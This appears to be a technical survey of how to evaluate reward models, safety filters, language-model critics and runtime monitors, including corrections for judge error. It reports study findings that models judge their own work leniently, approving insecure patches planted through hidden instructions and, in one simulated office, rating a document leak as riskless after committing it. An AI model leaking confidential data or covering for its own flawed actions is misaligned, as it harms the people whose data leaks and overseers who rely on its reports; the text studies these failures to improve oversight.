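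A useful distance must also ignore *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. If a warehouse robot gains a point for every metre towards the loading bay and loses one for every metre away, and γ is 1, every route between the same two places gets the same total bonus. With discounting, the bonuses along a whole run still add up to an amount that depends only on where the run began, so they can't change which policy is best.

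*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which first strips out shaping and then computes

√((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A small distance limits how much the optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other. In experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward would do, even in new environments.

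EPIC removes shaping by averaging the reward over combinations of states and actions, including transitions that the environment does not allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes a replacement that uses only possible transitions. Skalse and colleagues object that, under their definition of regret, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward.

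Their own distances, called STARC metrics, give both limits. One way to compute such a distance replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)]

This is the advantage of action a, which Setlur and colleagues also used to measure progress in a solution. V^π is the value of any fixed policy π under that reward. The method rescales both results to the same size and measures the difference between them. The choice of π changes the distance, but the distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any distance with both limits must agree with theirs up to constant factors.

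Computing a STARC distance involves no training, so a weak starting policy or a bad run can't affect the result. However, the evaluator must be able to query the true reward function. Nobody has one for human preferences, so in practice the calculation needs a stand-in such as ArmoRM. The evaluator must also know how the environment behaves, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. The regret bounds concern the worst case over all policies, so a large distance shows that some policy would exploit the reward model, but not that a particular training run would find it. The distance also ignores training speed. A reward model that returns the true reward divided by 100 has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward, but its reward variance is 10,000 times smaller, which slows training unless the developer rescales the rewards or the learning rate.

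### Best-of-N behind a safety filter

Systems that screen answers for safety often use two judges. A filter rejects answers that look unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. If the chosen answer is unsafe, either judge could be at fault, or the policy that wrote the answers could be. Nothing is trained at this stage, so a poor training run can't be the cause.

Wachi and colleagues split the failures exactly. Among cases in which at least one answer passes the filter,

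P(unsafe answer returned) = P(only unsafe answers passed) + P(both kinds passed and an unsafe one scored highest)

The test used 714 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a separate classifier supplied the safety labels. Then only the reward model was replaced, while the answers, filter decisions and labels stayed the same.

| With 256 candidates | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
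|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe answers passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Unsafe answer returned (rounded separately) | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The unsafe rate was 9.1% with a single candidate, where there is nothing to rank. Adding candidates raised the rate with Beaver and lowered it with Skywork. Since everything else was identical, the difference comes from how the two reward models rank the same answers. This design attributes the effect to one judge about as cleanly as any of these designs can. The attribution still depends on the classifier, which Wachi and colleagues do not treat as ground truth, and on the filter, because with a perfect filter both terms would be zero.

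They also derive a regret decomposition, which compares the system's true reward with that of a safe reference policy. It applies to a more cautious sampler that spreads its choices over the answers that pass, instead of always taking the top scorer. The shortfall is at most the sum of two parts. One covers the answers that passed the filter, and includes the reward model's error and the cost of spreading the choices. The other covers good answers that the filter wrongly rejected:

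R_max · √C · ε_g / (1 − b)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, ε_g is the filter's root-mean-square error, and b is the score an answer needs to pass. C is at least 1 and grows when the reference policy concentrates on answers the actual policy rarely writes, so a weak policy makes this part larger even if the filter is unchanged.

The bound is often too loose to use for diagnosis. The experiments set b at 0.95, so the formula divides by 0.05, and a filter error of 5% is enough for the bound to allow the loss of the entire reward. The bound also measures reward rather than harm, so an unsafe answer with a high true reward reduces the shortfall. The exact split is more useful for finding the cause of an unsafe result.

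In the 1.6% of cases where only unsafe answers passed the filter, either the policy wrote no safe answer or the filter rejected every safe one. Wachi and colleagues already have a safety label for all 256 answers to each prompt, including the rejected ones, so they could distinguish these cases by counting the safe answers before filtering.

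## Language-model critics on stored transcripts, live outputs and in action

A language-model critic can read a program, a proof or the record of an agent's session and describe what is wrong with it, whereas a reward model returns a number. An evaluator can test the critic on stored work with known errors, on work a model has just produced, or by letting its warnings change what an agent does next. The last test is the closest to deployment, but it is also the one in which the agent's behaviour most affects the critic's score.

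### Planted errors and natural errors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques Python code written by ChatGPT. They first tested it on subtle bugs that they had paid programmers to plant in ChatGPT's answers and describe. They also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a rater had pointed out during ordinary labelling.

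Planting an error gives the evaluator a definite right answer. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on general questions about its quality. But the planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. McAleese and colleagues also asked the programmers to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A test built this way understates how often that critic catches ordinary bugs, and may bias comparisons with a newer critic against it.

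The natural set is biased in the other direction, because someone had already caught every bug in it. To find errors that people miss, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two groups of answers differ, since the critic chose the first. Still, natural errors that raters miss clearly exist, and neither test set contains them.

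Which critic looked better depended on whether the bugs were planted or natural. A version of CriticGPT trained only by reinforcement learning missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received more training, and a ChatGPT version with an amount of training similar to CriticGPT's did worse than CriticGPT on both sets.

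A critic's score on another model's mistakes depends on what kinds of mistakes that model makes. Suppose a critic catches 90% of missing input checks and 30% of logic errors. Its recall is 78% if four in five stored errors are missing checks, but the same critic's recall falls to 42% on a new agent if four in five of that agent's errors are logic errors. An evaluator who reports recall for each kind of error can recalculate the average for a new agent, if the agent's logic errors are about as hard to spot as the stored ones.

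If a critic misses a bug in finished code, the error is the critic's, because the policy has no steps left to take. If it misses an error planted halfway through an agent's transcript, the miss is not clearly the critic's error, because the agent might still repair the problem.

### Models that judge their own work

Many coding agents review their own changes before submitting them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more leniently when the conversation implies that the model took it. They kept the action fixed and asked for a rating in three formats:

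- In the baseline format, the model sees the action in a new conversation, as something the user has supplied.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

They call a test "on-policy" if the model rates its own work and "off-policy" if it rates someone else's. Here the terms refer to who wrote the work, not to the reference used to grade the judge.

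In the main coding test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. At 0.89, the ratings scored the broken patch higher in about 11 of every 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, compared with 1 in 100 at baseline. The ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so lowering every score by the same amount would not correct this.

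Because the format doesn't change whether a patch works, the whole drop is monitor error.

The effect was larger in some safety tests. In one, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in the code to induce security flaws, then kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. Models were up to five times as likely to approve these patches when judging them as their own. The set contained no safe patches, so the test can't show whether a stricter format would also reject good work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer.

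Tests on other models' work can miss this bias entirely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Sonnet 4's own. That comparison changes the rater as well as the author, so it is weak evidence by itself. In a better experiment, each model rated patches from every model, including itself, and the inflation was concentrated in the cases where a model rated its own patches. However, the bias did not always require real authorship, since presenting an action as the model's own also lowered the model's risk ratings in computer-use scenarios with actions written in advance.

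Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. Allowing it to reason longer had no consistent effect. The simplest remedy is to move the work into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. A developer who keeps the follow-up format should test it on the model's own outputs, since a threshold chosen on stored examples may let through more bad work than expected. Khullar and colleagues studied short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is still unknown.

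### When warnings change the run

Even an accurate warning may not help the agent that receives it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) compared agents' outcomes on the same tasks with and without a critic that could interrupt them.

The critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It was trained on 7,636 steps from recorded agent runs, each labeled by whether its run eventually succeeded or failed, so its target was those agents' probability of failure. On 1,372 samples from tasks outside its training set, its AUROC was 0.94.

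It then supervised three agents built on the language models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. An estimated failure probability above 60% triggered one of two interventions. *Rollback* undid the agent's last action and let it try again. *Append* left the action in place and added a warning that the task might fail. A run could have at most three interventions, and the agent could take at most 15 actions.

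On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, rollback cut MiniMax's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM's rate stayed at 70.3% with the critic's raw estimates and fell to 68.7% after Vasudev and colleagues recalibrated them. On GAIA, a harder set of 30 tasks for general assistants, MiniMax's best result with the critic was 16.7%, compared with 46.7% without it.

#### Recoveries and disruptions

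An intervention can change the outcome in two ways. A *recovery* is a task that the agent fails alone and completes with the critic. A *disruption* is a task that it completes alone and fails with the critic. If the agent alone fails a share p of tasks, the critic recovers a share r of those failures, and it disrupts a share d of the successes, the change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when

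p > d/(r + d)

or, equivalently, when the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), exceed the disruption–recovery ratio, d/r. If a critic disrupts 30% of successes and recovers 10% of failures, the ratio is 3, and the agent must fail more than 75% of the time for the critic to help. An agent that usually succeeds has many successes to lose and few failures to recover.

#### Substituting a perfect judge

To find out how much a better critic could help, Vasudev and colleagues calculated the result for a perfect judge, which would predict every failure correctly and intervene only in runs that fail without help. It never interrupts a success, so d is zero and the gain is p·r. The table gives their success rates on HotPotQA with recalibrated estimates and rollback. The last three columns follow from those rates. Recoveries are the perfect judge's success rate minus that of the agent alone, and disruptions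 are the perfect judge's success rate minus the real critic's.

| Agent | Alone | With the critic | With a perfect judge | Recoveries per 100 tasks | Disruptions per 100 tasks | Failure rate needed for a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 7.7 | 10.0 | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 4.7 | 6.3 | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 68.0% | 4.0 | 30.0 | 81% |

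Perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 percentage points. MiniMax would still have failed 32% of tasks. The judge would have flagged all of these failures, so prediction error cannot explain them. They come from the agent, the type of intervention, or questions that no available method could answer. Substituting perfect prediction therefore separates the agent's part from prediction error, although the agent's performance still depends on the particular correction it receives.

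Changing the correction separates the two a little further, and shows that a more informative message can help one agent and harm another. In one variant, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation of the suspected problem to replace the standard warning. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57% without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues report a disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1 for MiniMax, which is close to the ratio of task counts in the table, 30 to 4. The formula, however, uses rates, which give a ratio of about 4.2 for MiniMax. This is lower because the agent has more successes to disrupt than failures to recover. Another set of counts in the paper, 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, would imply almost no change in success. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of 26 points, so those counts may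 refer to individual interventions instead of tasks.

#### How much is chance

Agents don't give the same answer every time, so some tasks would switch between success and failure even without a critic. Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the success rate for an agent that makes two complete attempts, with a perfect judge choosing the better one. This raised the success rate by 11 points for Qwen and MiniMax and by 6.7 for GLM.

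If Qwen ran twice on 100 tasks without the critic, the second run would complete about 11 tasks that the first failed. It would also fail about 11 that the first completed, because both runs have the same average success rate. The 7.7 recoveries and 10 disruptions attributed to the critic are therefore no more than chance would produce, and the same is true of GLM's. Only MiniMax's 30 disruptions are far above the level expected from chance. Running each agent twice without the critic and counting the tasks whose outcome changes would give a baseline to subtract.

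The figures for two attempts also suggest that a judge is better used to choose between finished runs than to interrupt one. Choosing offered more potential gain and can't derail an agent, but it requires a second run and a judge that can tell which run is better. In a small trial, the critic chose correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

#### The critic's share of the harm

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. This is convincing for the possible gain, which stays small even with perfect prediction, but less so for the losses, which required both false alarms and an agent that handled them badly. Every disruption starts with an unnecessary alarm, so a perfect critic would have caused none, and MiniMax would have reached 68% instead of 38%.

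The critic raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one run of 100 tasks with Qwen, it intervened three or more times in 78 tasks, but only 42 would have failed without it. It therefore repeatedly interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen would have completed alone. This may be partly because AUROC doesn't test the alarm threshold. The test samples also came from only 21 tasks, so the critic could have scored well largely by recognising the hard ones, as in the example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, since Qwen did worse with the critic than alone at all six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9.

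A comparison with an uninformed judge supports this reading. With random interventions at the critic's usual rate, Qwen succeeded 49% of the time. With the real critic, it succeeded 51% of the time in the same comparison, 54% at the critic's best threshold, and 54.7% on average in the main experiment. With the perfect judge, it succeeded 64.7% of the time. The real critic therefore provided 2 to 6 of the 16 points between random interventions and the perfect judge, and some of that gap is due to luck. Four larger critics, each with 14 billion parameters, all had a lower AUROC than the small one, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task.

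Comparing GLM with MiniMax makes the agent's effect on the outcome easier to see. Before recalibration, the critic interrupted them about equally often, 2.5 and 2.8 times per task, yet with rollback GLM lost nothing on HotPotQA and MiniMax lost 26 points. The critic was also less accurate for MiniMax (AUROC 0.90, compared with 0.97 for GLM), so its accuracy could explain some of the difference. Sending both agents the same pattern of right and wrong alarms would show whether it does.

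#### How a correct answer gets lost

All the disruptions Vasudev and colleagues traced began in the first two steps, on tasks the agent would otherwise have finished almost immediately. One task was to name the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at the start, but the critic intervened and the agent began a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering.

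This happened often with MiniMax, where the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The step limit is therefore part of the problem, and some of the agent's apparent weakness might disappear if each rollback came with extra steps.

Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA with interventions allowed only after step 5, about the same as with the best version of the critic. But delaying interventions lowered performance on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where Qwen completed 5.8% of tasks alone, 7.9% with ordinary rollback and 4.3% with late rollback only.

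#### A pilot before deployment

ALFWorld was also the only benchmark where the critic helped. Qwen improved the most, with its success rate rising from 5.8% to 8.6% when the system appended warnings. GLM gained at most 1.1 points and MiniMax at most 0.5. Vasudev and colleagues treat Qwen's 2.8-point gain as an indication of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

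They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the critic, to estimate the failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate was about 56%. At those recovery and disruption rates, the critic should help when the failure rate is above 82%, and it did help Qwen.

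Such a pilot needs few resources and could have prevented the large losses with MiniMax, but it is less decisive in close cases. The reported rates are consistent with 150 runs in which only 16 succeeded without the critic and the critic disrupted 9 of those 16. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The rule also predicts something only when it applies the pilot's p, r and d to later tasks, because on the pilot runs themselves it just restates whether successes rose or fell. Here, rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.1 on the full set of 202 tasks.

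### Grading a critique by the repair

A model can also use a critic's critique to correct a finished answer. Evaluators adopted this design because a correct verdict can come with useless reasons. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people rate critiques from an earlier benchmark that checks only the verdict. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of critiques, but nearly a third of those were low quality. Another 14.6% of the critiques were good despite a wrong verdict.

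In RealCritic, a model reads a problem and a proposed solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. The critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right. About half of the 2,093 proposed solutions are already correct, so a model that approves everything scores about 50%. A critic's score rises from that baseline by the share of solutions it fixes and falls by the share it makes wrong, just as recoveries and disruptions determine an agent's result.

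Of the six models, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored highest at 65.6%. The others scored between 55.1% and 61.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%, which is worse than leaving every solution unchanged. When models criticised their own solutions, five of the six ended up with fewer correct answers than before.

These scores combine finding errors with fixing them. Suppose one model finds 80% of errors and can repair half of those, while another finds 50% and can repair 90% of those. The first repairs 40% of the wrong solutions and the second 45%, so the second gets the better critic score even though it misses more errors. A model may also ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem from scratch, which could raise its score. Qwen2.5-72B-Math averaged 67.6% when it solved problems directly and 58.7% when it corrected other models' solutions.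 Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage models from ignoring the proposed solution.

Using the same repairer for every critic removes part of this problem. *CriticEval* (2024) tested each of two repairers with each of three sources of feedback. The table gives the scores of the corrected answers on tasks with objective grading.

| Source of feedback | Repaired by InternLM2-20B | Repaired by Llama2-70B |
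|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 7.15 | 5.33 |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.33 | 12.47 |
| Humans | 50.50 | 42.34 |

Comparing scores within a column shows the effect of the feedback, and comparing them within a row shows the effect of the repairer. Repairs based on human feedback scored 30 to 40 points higher than those based on the better model's feedback. With the same human feedback, the two repairers' scores differed by 8 points, a gap the critic cannot have caused. Which repairer scored higher also depended on who wrote the feedback. A score from one repairer therefore reliably measures only how useful the critic is to that repairer.

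### Scoring detection and helpfulness separately

McAleese and colleagues had raters score each critique separately on whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how helpful it was overall. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. The researchers could adjust the length of critiques with a search procedure, but they did not know which balance between caught and invented bugs would be best for training a model.

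Separate scores also show what a human reviewer adds. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than those working alone. They also included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did, often by deleting some of its comments.

Better detection did not always lead to better decisions. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was outmatched, because they sampled ChatGPT many times to find suitable solutions but sampled the critic only once per solution. Measuring only the contractors' choices would not have shown whether the critic had missed the bug or the contractor had ignored a good warning.

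### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Engineers who monitor machine vision have a more general set of measures for a monitor in use. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare the system with its monitor, the system without it, and an ideal system whose vision makes no mistakes. They assume that the rest of the ideal system then acts as well as possible. The three measures are averages over situations:

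- *Safety gain* is the safety of the monitored system minus that of the unmonitored one.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety of the ideal system minus that of the monitored one.
- *Availability cost* is the progress on the task that the unmonitored system makes minus the progress of the monitored one.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the unmonitored system's shortfall from the ideal, because the monitored system's term cancels out. If safety means avoiding failure and the ideal system is the safest possible, this sum is the policy gap. On the wet ramp, Judge A's alarm cuts the loss rate from 40% to the fallback's 8%, against an ideal of 5%. The safety gain is 32 points and the residual hazard is 3, which add up to the 35-point gap. Judge B raises no alarm, so its safety gain is zero and its residual hazard is 35 points.

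The sum does not depend on the monitor, so any monitor can look more useful on a poor system. Residual hazard also combines missed alarms with weak responses to alarms. All 3 points left under Judge A come from the fallback, whereas the 35 left under Judge B come from alarms it failed to raise. Replacing the monitor with a perfect judge would separate the two causes here, as it would for ReGuard's failures.

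Guerin and colleagues scored two monitors first by whether they caught errors in the vision model, then by what happened to the whole system. One monitor could stop a simulated car when the pedestrian detector seemed unreliable. The other could reject a drone's emergency landing sites.

| System | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
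| Car | Accidents and time moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | not measured |
| Drone | Safety of the site chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not measured |

Measured by detector errors, the car's monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. In the simulation, it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. An alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm near the start could eliminate nearly all of that run's driving time. The share of accidents prevented is uncertain because there were only 53 simulations, and the figures are consistent with eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. The loss of driving time is too large to be due to chance.

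For the drone, the share of hazard removed fell from 80% to about a third. If the monitor rejects a safe site, the drone may have nowhere better to go and will open a parachute wherever it is. A false alarm can therefore reduce safety as well as availability, and the monitor's safety gain was negative on some images.

The failure-prevention study counted only completed tasks, so it could not separate safety from availability. A critic that stops an agent from deleting a customer's database but leaves the task unfinished improves safety and reduces availability. Measuring both effects requires separate records of harm and task completion.

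*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulator tests that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, which yields both measures directly. Estimating them from stored data still requires a simplification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the three measures to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It treats each image independently, so its availability cost is the share of good images that the monitor rejects. Depending on how the aircraft responds, one rejection may cause a delay of a fraction of a second or force the pilot to abandon the landing.

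## Correcting for judge error with labelled samples and crossed designs

Developers often grade a policy by applying a judge to thousands of finished runs and reporting the alarm rate as the policy's failure rate. False alarms then make the policy look more dangerous than it is, and missed failures make it look safer.

### From an alarm rate to a failure rate

Medical screening has the same problem, because an imperfect test miscounts the sick, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. It needs two facts about the judge. *Sensitivity* (recall) is the share of failed runs that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe runs that it passes. Both kinds of run contribute alarms:

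alarm rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

The tutorial *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves this equation for the unknown:

failure rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 18% of Policy P's runs and 24% of Policy Q's. The corrected failure rates are 0.08/0.7 = 11.4% for P and 0.14/0.7 = 20% for Q. The raw alarm rates overstate P's failure rate and understate the difference between the two policies.

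The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags safe and failed runs at the same rate. It can also give a negative estimate if, by chance, the alarm rate is below the false-alarm rate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a paper on antibody tests, replaces negative estimates with zero.

Rare failures are hard to measure this way. With the judge above, doubling the failure rate from 1% to 2% raises the alarm rate only from 10.7% to 11.4%. Most alarms are also false when failures are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that 25% of its best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of cases contained a fault, compared with 63% if 5% did.

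### Why sensitivity may not transfer

The calculation for Q assumed that the judge catches 80% of every policy's failures. If Q's failures are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them, the same 24% alarm rate implies a failure rate of 0.14/0.5 = 28%. We can't determine from the alarm rate alone whether Q's failure rate is 20% or 28%.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) derive the size of this error. When only sensitivity differs, it is the true failure rate times the change in sensitivity, divided by the formula's denominator. For Q that is 0.28 × (0.6 − 0.8)/0.7, or −8 percentage points. The error can also reverse a ranking. If Q had set off alarms in 16% of runs, its true failure rate would have been 12%, but the shared correction would have given 8.6% and made Q look safer than P.

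For a judge that looks only at starting states, sensitivity changes with the policy even if every alarm stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 starting states, the judge raised 270 alarms. Measured against the installed policy's outcomes, its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 97%, and the formula correctly converts the 27% alarm rate into a 30% failure rate. If developers replace that policy with the safest possible one, the judge still raises 270 alarms, so the formula still gives 30% when used with the old sensitivity and specificity. But the new policy fails from only 10% of the states, and measured against its outcomes, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 80%.

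Language-model judges show large differences of this kind. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs in the shortest third but only 18–48% in the longest third (success is the "positive" class here). An agent that takes longer routes would therefore look worse than it is. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it does not show that length itself causes the drop.

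*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests the shared correction on two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same judge accuracy figures put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. Checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between models would have exposed the problem here, but this check can miss it. In mathematics, the difference in judge accuracy was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind when the two models were almost tied.

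The accuracy figures are also specific to the prompt used to measure them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's written rulebook (its "policy") without changing the meaning flipped roughly 3% to 22% of verdicts on unambiguous cases, depending on the model.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who labels a random sample of the new policy's own runs does not have to assume that the judge's sensitivity transfers from other policies. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) gives a correct estimate whatever that sensitivity is. It takes the judge's alarm rate on the many unlabelled runs and adds the average difference between label and verdict on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge flags 24% of 10,000 runs by Policy Q, and people check another 200. They find 56 failures, while the judge flags 48 of the same 200. The judge undercounted by 8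 in 200, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 24% + 4% = 28%.

A refinement, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

failure rate = labelled failure rate + λ × (unlabelled alarm rate − labelled alarm rate)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for Policy Q is about 0.54. The table gives the expected margins for this example.

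| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's alarm rate alone | 24% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 labels alone | 28% | ±6.2 points |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction, using the same 200 labels | 28% | ±10.2 points |
| PPI | 28% | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 28% | ±5.3 points |

The alarm rate alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but its estimate is wrong. The sensitivity–specificity correction is less precise than using the labels alone, because it divides every sampling error by 0.5, which doubles it. PPI++ makes the best use of the judge, but the judge's 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 74 extra labels would.

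Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is at least as precise as the sensitivity–specificity correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. They also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to another, with 10% of the comparisons labelled. The 90% intervals were 0.27–0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35–0.44 for PPI and 0.76–0.96 for the sensitivity–specificity correction, which covers most of the scale from 0 to 1. Each pair of chatbots had 41 to 49 labels, and a standard 90% interval from those labels alone would be at most about 0.26 wide, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

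Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when the sensitivity–specificity correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of labels to grade the policy directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be better, and higher if failures are rare or very common. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met this condition, although one judge did on an easier benchmark. Their corrected 95% intervals for the win rates of six chatbots were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true rate 95–99% of the time.

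Lee and colleagues still prefer the sensitivity–specificity correction because it tolerates a change in the failure rate. Suppose the 200 labels for Policy Q came from an older policy that failed half the time, and the judge caught 60% of failures and passed 90% of safe runs for both policies. PPI would add the old policy's 15-point undercount to Q's 24% and report 39%, whereas the sensitivity–specificity correction would still give 28%. PPI requires the labels to be a random sample of the new policy's runs, while the sensitivity–specificity correction requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both policies. For a new policy, PPI's requirement is safer to rely on because the evaluator can guarantee it by randomly selecting the runs to label.

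#### Random audits

Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits by default and allow some kinds of run to get more checks than others. A model first predicts each run's outcome from the judge's verdict and features such as length. For an audited run, the evaluator adds a correction:

(outcome − prediction) / probability of an audit

Suppose a run had a 10% chance of being audited and the model predicted a 30% chance that it would fail. If the audit finds that the run failed, the correction is (1 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 7. Dividing by 0.1 makes the audited run represent ten similar ones. The average of the corrected predictions is unbiased even if the original predictions are poor, as long as the auditors are right.

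In simulations with four agents, assuming the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. When people audited a sample of each agent's own runs, the bias was below 0.3 points. Estimating the judge's accuracy separately for 48 kinds of run worked less well than auditing. Even with 4,800 labels, about a fifth of the runs were in categories with too few examples, and the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people audited 12% of the agent's own runs. Targeting the audits at uncertain runs helped little, because uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

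Standard 95% intervals are also unreliable when an audit stops as soon as the interval looks convincing. In 200 simulated audits with a check after every run, these intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

### Setting an alarm threshold with a guarantee

Labelled runs can also set the alarm threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored language models as they wrote. A judge scored the safety of the output after each step, and the alarm sounded the first time the score fell below a fixed threshold. *Risk control* chooses the highest threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit. If the limit is 5% and the developer has 199 safe runs, the alarm may sound on at most 9, because the rule counts one extra run as a false alarm: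 (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold with too many false alarms. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for, say, 90% of samples. With 199 runs, an exact binomial bound would then allow only 5 false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues use a different bound with the same tradeoff.

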